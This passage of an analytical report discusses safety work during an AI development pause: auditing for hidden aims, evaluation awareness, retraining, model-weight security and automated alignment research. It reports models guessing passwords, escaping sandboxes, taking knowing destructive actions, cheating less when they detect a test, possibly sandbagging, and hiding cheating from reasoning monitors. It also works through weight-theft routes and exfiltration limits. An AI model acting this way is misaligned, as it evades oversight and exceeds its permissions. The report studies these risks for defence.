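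Three days is encouragingly short, but the auditors worked under favourable conditions. They had good reason to suspect that there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described it explicitly. An aim that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The fourth team's failure is only one result, but it is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on outside auditors with ordinary access.

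Later in 2025, Anthropic gave an automated agent the same problem. It found the aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Models have become far more capable since then. Before a pause, a developer could repeat the exercise on a current model, with a subtler aim and no revealing documents, and learn much more about what its present audit would miss.

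### Finding a known kind of problem

Auditors work fastest when they know what a problem looks like. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff read some episodes by hand and noticed that a few computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. Some of these tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password, so the model learned to guess one or, in extreme cases, to create new access keys. Anthropic built a separate test for this behaviour, in which all of its production models tried to guess the login details every time. Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the login screen in about 20% of trials.

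Anthropic then audited every environment of this type and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Its routine checks had missed these faults because it had used weaker models to look for loopholes and had not rerun the checks on older environments after improving them. A company that pauses with a much stronger model should expect some of its old clean results to no longer hold.

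The whole search was finished during the development of one model. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on them. A developer with only a few months would face the same choice between using the model it has and spending weeks or months on a better one.

Auditors who know what problem they are looking for may not need elaborate interpretability tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike the detector's training examples. Simple probes on the model's raw activations did better. The team concluded that autoencoders were less useful than it had hoped and shifted its effort to other work.

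Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts researchers already know but good at discovering ones they have not thought of. Anthropic's auditing exercise fits that view, since the blue teams did not know what to build a probe for. The DeepMind result is still useful to a company with little time, because probes take far fewer resources to build and run than a dictionary of millions of features.

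Known problems can also go unnoticed in settings nobody has tested. An outside partner gave Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, access to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to read. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on that test. Anthropic rated the incident minor because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

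Anthropic lists blind spots in its automated audit, such as very long tasks, several models working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model cannot complete without leaving its sandbox. Some of these gaps take weeks to narrow. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that by 22 September, less than two months after disclosing the July break-ins, Anthropic had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

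### Explaining what a model did

The break-ins show how much slower explanation is. To find out how common such behaviour was, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. All four had happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

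This explains how the models got the opportunity, but not why they carried on when the evidence suggested that the targets were real. Interpretability has partly answered a similar question. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least in those cases. Researchers still have to find out what in the training made the model willing to go ahead, which usually means training other models under altered conditions and comparing them.

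Interpretability tools also have to be prepared before use. A sparse autoencoder describes the internal activity of the model it was built for. After a new pre-training run, the same idea may correspond to a different pattern of activity, so researchers must record the new model's activity, train a new autoencoder, label its features and check the labels. Further training of the same model causes smaller changes, but the old tools still need retesting.

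The best public indication of how long this takes comes from small models. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024, about five weeks after releasing the first of those models, though its researchers may have started before the release. They used about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took, and stored about 20 million gigabytes of model activity. A frontier model would need far more compute and storage. Even so, Anthropic had internal readings for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out seven weeks apart. A company with an experienced team and working software can probably rebuild its tools in weeks. One that first has to recruit the team and write the software would probably spend the whole pause doing so.

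Even a rebuilt dictionary covers only part of a model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the dictionary held about 3% of the model's concepts. Researchers had traced by hand only a few of the circuits through which features combine into a line of reasoning.

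A newer approach may save some of this labour by translating internal activity directly into words. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. The best oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when the model's input text contained no trace of them. They matched or beat the best rival method on three of four tests.

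A translator that puts a model's internal activity into words is useful during a short pause because auditors can ask it about things nobody has yet labelled. However, it must be trained to read each new model, and its answers may be fluent but wrong. Auditors should treat them as leads to check by other means, such as searching the training data or changing the activity and watching what the model does.

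### Why a clean audit cannot rule out a hidden aim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning an unnoticed, seriously harmful disposition that affects their behaviour generally. It concludes that this is "very unlikely" but does not claim to have ruled it out.

Anthropic gives four arguments for this conclusion. Its earlier models did not turn out that way. Its experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models make an accidental case look somewhat unlikely. The specific training these models received also makes it somewhat unlikely, and the alignment assessment itself makes it unlikely. The audit is therefore only part of the case, and Anthropic does not treat any one argument as decisive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again rates the risk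 of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the August report for the reasons.

For each new model, Anthropic describes what has changed since the full report. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted in November that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities had weakened the argument from the alignment assessment, but said the conclusion still stood because it had more support than it needed. thezvi largely agrees for now, but fears that a company that judges one small change at a time may keep an argument long after it has stopped being true. This is a particular danger near the threshold, where the model is the product of many small changes. Before relying on such an argument during a pause, a developer should work through it again from the beginning.

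**Models increasingly recognise tests.** Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions of the newest model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real use. Models do not always mention such suspicions, so Anthropic also looks for them in the models' internal activity. On 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

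The effect of this is much less clear. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might misbehave because it believes nothing is at stake. Kumari adds in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to get itself released or to avoid closer monitoring.

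Outsiders found a sign within a couple of days that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison of prompts covers a single environment. Still, it shows that a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is poor evidence that a model is honest.

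Anthropic's own sandbox tests are open to the same doubt. In more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Recognising the test could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

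A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal features that represent being tested and run the same scenarios again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, and deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model. The company called the result moderately concerning but released the model. Suppressing features can disrupt a model in other ways, so some of the rise may be a side effect. But a developer that already has the features could run this test within days, and should publish how much the behaviour changed along with the awareness score.

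**Written reasoning is becoming a weaker check.** Several of the plans for a safety window depend on a readable chain of thought, but OpenAI has reported that its newest model's written reasoning became harder to monitor. Its researchers showed in 2025 how training can cause this. When they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without doing so.

Auditors who cannot follow a model's reasoning have to rely more on its behaviour and on the small part of its internal features that they understand. A company could not easily restore readable reasoning during a pause of a few months, because this may require repeating part of the training. It can avoid making the reasoning even harder to read by not basing training rewards on the reasoning text.

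These problems are worst when someone has deliberately hidden an aim, such as a secret loyalty to one person. Even for accidental aims, an auditor could not check a finite list of situations and then stop looking. In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. If Anthropic reaches it, audits will become much more useful, but they might still miss a competent schemer.

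### Auditing, retraining and auditing again

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman, whose checklist also dealt with this period, proposes a way of working that does not require proof. A developer cannot be sure of aligning a model at the first attempt, but can set up enough independent checks to notice a failure and try again. Bowman compares these checks to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters.

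The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times along the way, using many methods each time. If an audit finds a warning sign, staff look for the probable cause in the training records, in earlier versions of the model and in its internal features. They then go back to the stage before the problem arose, change the training and rerun it from there. Once a model passes, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning appears, staff look for the cause again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change its plans and explain publicly, as well as it can, why alignment looks so hard.

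Bowman thinks that about half a dozen good checks would be enough for models of roughly human ability. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving any trace of the plan in its reasoning or internal features, and distinguish real opportunities from many artificial ones. At the time, he could say that almost no naturally misaligned model had clearly been beyond the reach of thorough testing. The incidents of 2026 do not clearly refute him, since the models hid little. But they happened in test environments that nobody had checked carefully enough, and models have become much better at recognising tests since then.

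The main danger of retraining until a model passes the checks is that this selects for models that evade them. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 5% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, about 49% are. A long run of failures suggests that aligned models are rare, so the developer should have much less trust in a model that eventually passes.

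The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Staff who understand the cause of a failure can make the next model more likely to be aligned. If they only remove the symptom, they may teach the model to hide the problem, as Greenblatt and Larsen warn about scheming. Bowman guesses that an excellent set of checks might remain reliable over thousands of attempts, whereas a developer with only two or three checks could get unlucky after a handful.

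In a short pause, time would probably be the tighter limit. Anthropic needed about a month in spring 2026 just to rebuild its training environments. If a full round of diagnosis, retraining and auditing also took a month, a three-month pause would allow three rounds. That may be enough to correct a problem with an obvious cause, such as tasks that reward guessing passwords, but it would leave little time to fix one that required repeating pre-training. Bowman concedes that his approach works only if competitors and regulators give the developer as much time as it turns out to need. He also expects it to fail for models that are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since they might get past the checks in ways no human tester had imagined.

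The checks need testing before anyone depends on them. Bowman would test them much as his checklist tests control measures, by having researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes. Any model that does pass reveals a gap the developer can close. If none passes, the result covers only the models the researchers tried, and far more misaligned models are possible than any team could build. A company could start this testing now on its existing models, and would then enter a pause knowing which checks to trust.

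## Securing model weights: what can be hardened in months

An alignment audit covers only the copy of the model the auditors examined. As Hobbhahn warned, a thief could run another copy without any safeguards. The results also mean little if somebody tampered with the model before the audit. For these reasons, nearly every list puts security at or near the top.

Theft of model weights can cut short the time a developer has for safety work. Suppose a developer leads by four months and plans to spend three of them on safety work, but a rival government copies its best model in the first week. RAND (2024) points out that to run the model, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The rival can use its copies to develop a successor while the developer pauses for safety work, so the developer loses most of its lead.

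Tampering is harder to notice. An attacker who can alter training data, test software or monitoring logs can make an unsafe model look safe, and staff would not know which results to discard.

### RAND's five security levels

The security levels that Hobbhahn and others use come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also described the defences a developer would need against five classes of attacker.

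| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, two independent layers of defence |
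| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed.

RAND named eight urgent measures in 2024 and thought a company could finish most of them within about a year if it prioritized them. It recommended that the company write a security plan aimed at weight theft, gather all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, and cut the number of people with access. It also recommended hardening the software through which staff use the weights, watching for disloyal insiders, building several layers of defence, and paying skilled outsiders to attack them. The eighth, confidential computing, is harder. It keeps the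 weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that is using them.

Defences against the most capable states could take much longer to develop and install, and RAND gives five years as an example. In 2024 it judged that this level of security, which it calls SL5, was not yet possible.

RAND's upper security levels are educated guesses. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The study also deals almost entirely with theft, so a company could follow all its advice and still be vulnerable to tampering.

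### How close the companies are

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart said that companies did not publish their security levels. She guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 have probably raised their security, but they don't show which level either company has reached because, as RAND stresses, strong protection against one kind of attack cannot make up for a gap elsewhere.

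The companies' commitments were also modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, complained that in their 2025 frameworks Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific security measures for models that made biological terrorism more likely. Nevo thought the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states.

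Thiergart now helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI companies. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the requirements that a company must start work on years ahead. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques the public won't learn for years.

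This timetable is hard to fit into a short safety window. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028, which may be before SL5 is available. Even with the buildings and chips ready, activating SL5 would take six months, twice the delay that Hobbhahn's hypothetical company would accept.

Official standards are also at an early stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft in which NIST, the American standards agency, analyses the threats to AI data centres and proposes basic protections. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's work.

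### What takes weeks, months and years

RAND's two estimates, one year and five years, are too coarse for planning a pause. The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggests that some individual measures take much less time.

A company can cut access to the weights within weeks because this mostly means removing permissions. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits its output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some of its experts wanted to go down to the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. In that time, a company can also track down stray copies, require two people to approve sensitive changes, and fix known flaws.

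A company with spare hardware can probably also isolate a small cluster in weeks. The simplest version is a guarded room of computers with no outside connections, where approved staff work freely but cannot bring devices in or out. RAND finds this promising for flexible research but expensive to scale up. Anthropic's restricted clusters are a similar but larger effort.

Staff can also quickly check for some kinds of tampering by keeping a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing it with what is running. This detects only tampering that happens after they make the copy.

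Setting a limit on outgoing data takes months because engineers must first find every route out and measure the legitimate traffic on each. The connections that OpenAI left open in August show how easily a company can misjudge one of these routes.

Vetting also takes months. RAND calls for background checks on all employees, and thorough screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of stealing data, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. This makes it worthwhile to train people to report such behaviour, and the training is fairly cheap. For the most sensitive jobs, Thiergart and colleagues also recommend interviewing candidates and their references, but they are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.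 A developer that plans to move staff onto safety work during a pause should vet them beforehand, or they may spend much of the pause waiting for clearance.

Chips take years to change, longer than other defenses, because their designers fix the main security features early. A company that wants better protection has to ask for it while the manufacturer is still planning the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks.

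The buildings need a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding, almost no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Builders should include the shielding from the start. The supply chain needs approved manufacturers and physical inspection of critical parts, sometimes by X-ray.

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and to need government involvement. He also proposes small pilot facilities that can run a finished model but not pre-train one. In an emergency, they could house a model that turns out, after training, to need the strongest protection. This may be his most useful idea for a safety window, because auditors mostly need to run a model that already exists, though someone would still have to build the facilities first.

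### How long theft takes under a data limit

Model weights are far larger than most files worth stealing, which helps the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued earlier that limiting uploads might therefore make weights much easier to secure than other data.

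The minimum time to steal weights over the network is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the daily limit on all outgoing traffic. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 GB) and the limit is 1 GB a day, copying all of them would take at least 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

But a thief doesn't need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a version with 4 bits per weight still works decently at a quarter of the size. RAND also says that in some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size. RAND advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file's size, which here leaves 100 GB and reduces the time to 100 days.

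| Total allowance | Time to take 1,000 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 5% of the file a year (about 0.14 GB a day) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (about 0.03 GB a day) | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND gives the 5% limit as an example for SL4, where it covers every outside connection, and the 1% limit as an example for SL3, where it covers only servers on which staff run their own code. An allowance of 1 GB a day would barely protect the model through a 90-day pause, provided the thief had not started before the pause began. The 5% limit leaves a much safer margin.

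The limit has to apply to the total across all accounts. RAND also suggests allowing approved researchers 1 GB a month each, with up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 GB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. If everyone used the full quota, 600 GB would leave in a year, 60 times the amount in RAND's 1% example.

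Ordinary business makes tight upload limits difficult. In a reply to readers, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls it reasonably likely that a company's normal outgoing traffic from its best model is about as large as the weights. A limit of 5% a year would then stop the company from selling that model in the usual way. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way around this, since text compresses better than weights do. A weaker model would write the full reply and put questions to the best model, which would send out only a few bits at a time in answer.

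The problem is smaller during a pause if the developer keeps its newest model from customers, because the limit then has to let through only the results of internal work. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). But a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a hard drive or keep poisoned data from coming in.

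### What security costs the researchers

The strictest measures also slow down the safety staff, who have the least time to spare. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 does not allow outside an isolated network. A company that tightened access on the first day of a pause could lock out its own auditors. Companies should build and test interpretability tools that work under the restrictions before they need them.

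SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours for any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so ten successive changes would take at least ten days. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights and require every program to be tested and signed before it runs there. They also limit traffic between sites so severely that developers might be unable to train one model across several data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that common monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that containing a break-in means losing expensive computing time.

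RAND's experts argued most about these burdensome measures, and some thought limits on outgoing data were both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A pause weakens part of their objection, because slowing capability research matters little when the company has already stopped it. The objection still applies to safety research. If new restrictions halve the pace of that work, a three-month pause yields only as much as six weeks at the normal pace.

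### Secrets small enough to remember

A company can protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these methods. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's progress could do almost three times as much with the chips it already had.

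Limits on outgoing data are useless for protecting research ideas, because an important idea may fit in a few sentences. It may also be in code, meeting notes and the memory of everyone who worked on it. The main defence is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably reach the third of the paper's security levels and still operate much like ordinary businesses. The two highest levels might require shielded offices, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations.

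Compartmentalization can protect discoveries made during the pause if the company sets it up at the start, but it comes too late for secrets that hundreds of employees already know. Stolen methods are also slower to exploit than stolen weights, since the thief still has to train a model. A developer with only a few months should therefore probably secure the weights first, unless its rivals have enough compute to train a comparable model quickly.

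### Whether AI-assisted repair changes the timetable

RAND made both estimates before AI could find software flaws in bulk, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If models can also write and test the fixes, a company might finish a year's software work in weeks. It would have a further advantage during a pause if its security staff got each new model first, as Hobbhahn proposed.

Nevo doubts that defenders will benefit first. An attacker can immediately use a new tool against existing flaws, while a defender often has to evaluate a fix, get approval for it and install it on critical systems. Leading AI companies may have billions of lines of code, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

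Attackers can also target the repair tools. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code designed to deceive the AI systems that review it, and that there is no reliable way to detect such attacks. A scheming model would be worse, since it could leave a flaw for its own later use. Nevo wants the government to develop formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This could make AI repairs easier to trust, because a small, separate program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. People would still have to write the specification, or at least check it, to make sure it covers the right dangers.

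AI-assisted repair could plausibly make SL3 achievable for a company that already has most of the basics in place. It would help much less with SL5, since the slowest parts are buildings, chips and trusted suppliers. A model might speed up chip design, but a factory still has to make the chips and somebody has to install thousands of them.

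## Moving compute, staff and AI labour to safety work

A developer that stops training stronger models frees up chips, researchers, and AI agents that can work through the night. It could use them for more than repairing software, and most of the agendas propose moving all three to safety work. How much research this produces in a few months depends on whether the company actually reassigns them and on how much of the work still has to wait for a person.

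### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to move compute on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The plan, which resembled the later checklists, was to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, test whether it was aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

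Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. Tech Brew, citing an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share of compute at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

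Nobody had defined the promise precisely enough to enforce it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. OpenAI also tied the promise to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so if its total compute later grew tenfold, the promised fifth would be 2% of the new total.

OpenAI maintains that it is keeping its pledge. When senators asked about it in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), the company answered that it would still give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the commitment covered safety efforts "across the entire company". The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI expected many other teams to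 contribute, although it named the new team as its chief bet. The four-year pledge ends in July 2027, and OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let an outsider check whether it is being kept.

A company that wants to move compute in the first days of a pause should decide beforehand which chips will move, on what date, and who, if anyone, may refuse. It should also avoid depending on one executive's goodwill. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever, the team's co-leader, lost his influence, nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its compute. Anthropic's transfers in late 2026 suggest that staff may be easier to move, but they need chips to run experiments.

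### What share of compute to redirect

A legal minimum could replace such promises. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that each frontier company start by using about 5% of its compute for safety research, and later perhaps 25%. With that later split, another 70% would go to running models for outside customers, which keeps revenue coming in, and the remaining 5% could go to making models more capable.

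Regulators would struggle to enforce this, because most research mixes safety and capability work. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this share for capability research would then be paying for work that its competitors could use for free. But companies might keep their real production methods out of these experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to their best models. Alternatively, auditors could inspect unpublished work and estimate how much it helped the company's capabilities.

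Safety work would still produce some capability gains. In its forecasts, the group assumes that spending 25% on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly, which would double the effective capability share from 5% to 10%.

AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for enforcing a full pause is to make companies spend all their compute on outside customers. That would leave none for safety research, so the proposal is poorly suited to a period set aside for safety work. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research, but expects that doing so would make the pause harder to enforce.

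Any such rule must also specify whether running safeguards counts as safety work. If it does, a company could use up much of its safety share on monitoring as resource-intensive as OpenAI's without doing any research.

### Agents that repair known failures

More compute helps only if somebody has enough good experiments to run, and AI agents can now supply some of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them train ten faults out of small open models. The faults were:

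- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote down a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's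 general abilities.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to work out a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

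The comparison is biased towards the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed these problems. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they acknowledge that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

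In a smaller test, closer to what a developer would do during a pause, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the score is weak evidence of the model's alignment in general.

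Two days per fault would fit easily into a three-month window, but preparing the benchmarks could take much longer. Somebody has to notice the fault, build several tests for it and validate them. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalize. A company should therefore have its benchmarks ready before the pause, though it can't prepare any for faults nobody has discovered.

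### The same model on open-ended research

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works on tables. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

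They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents wrote papers reporting negative results that their evidence could not support.

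Each agent could also ask other AI systems for reviews, and these reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the same failures recurred, but this model spent its money too fast instead of too slowly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

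Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's organisers are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The models are no longer the newest, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Still, comparing the two studies is informative because both used Opus 4.8. An agent with 150 attempts that each take little compute, and a reliable score after each, can make progress without much judgement about which idea is best. The agents in the second study needed that judgement to decide what to test and when to start over.

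OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How much research fits into three months

A simple formula shows how much this human share matters. Suppose people must do a share *s* of the work, one step after another, and AI speeds up the rest by a factor *k*. A project that used to take one year now takes *s* years for the human part and (1 − *s*)/*k* years for the rest. The total speed-up is therefore

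1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

The table shows how many months of research at the old pace would fit into a three-month window.

| Speed-up of the AI's part (*k*) | People do 10% (*s* = 0.1) | People do 50% (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 15.8 months | 5.5 months |
| 100 times | 27.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Unlimited | 30 months | 6 months |

If people do half the work, raising the AI's speed from 10 to 100 times human speed adds only about two weeks of research. Cutting the human share to 10% and leaving the AI at 10 times human speed adds more than ten months. Hobbhahn's more ambitious example, a century of research in under a year, would require people to do less than 1% of the work, however fast the AI was.

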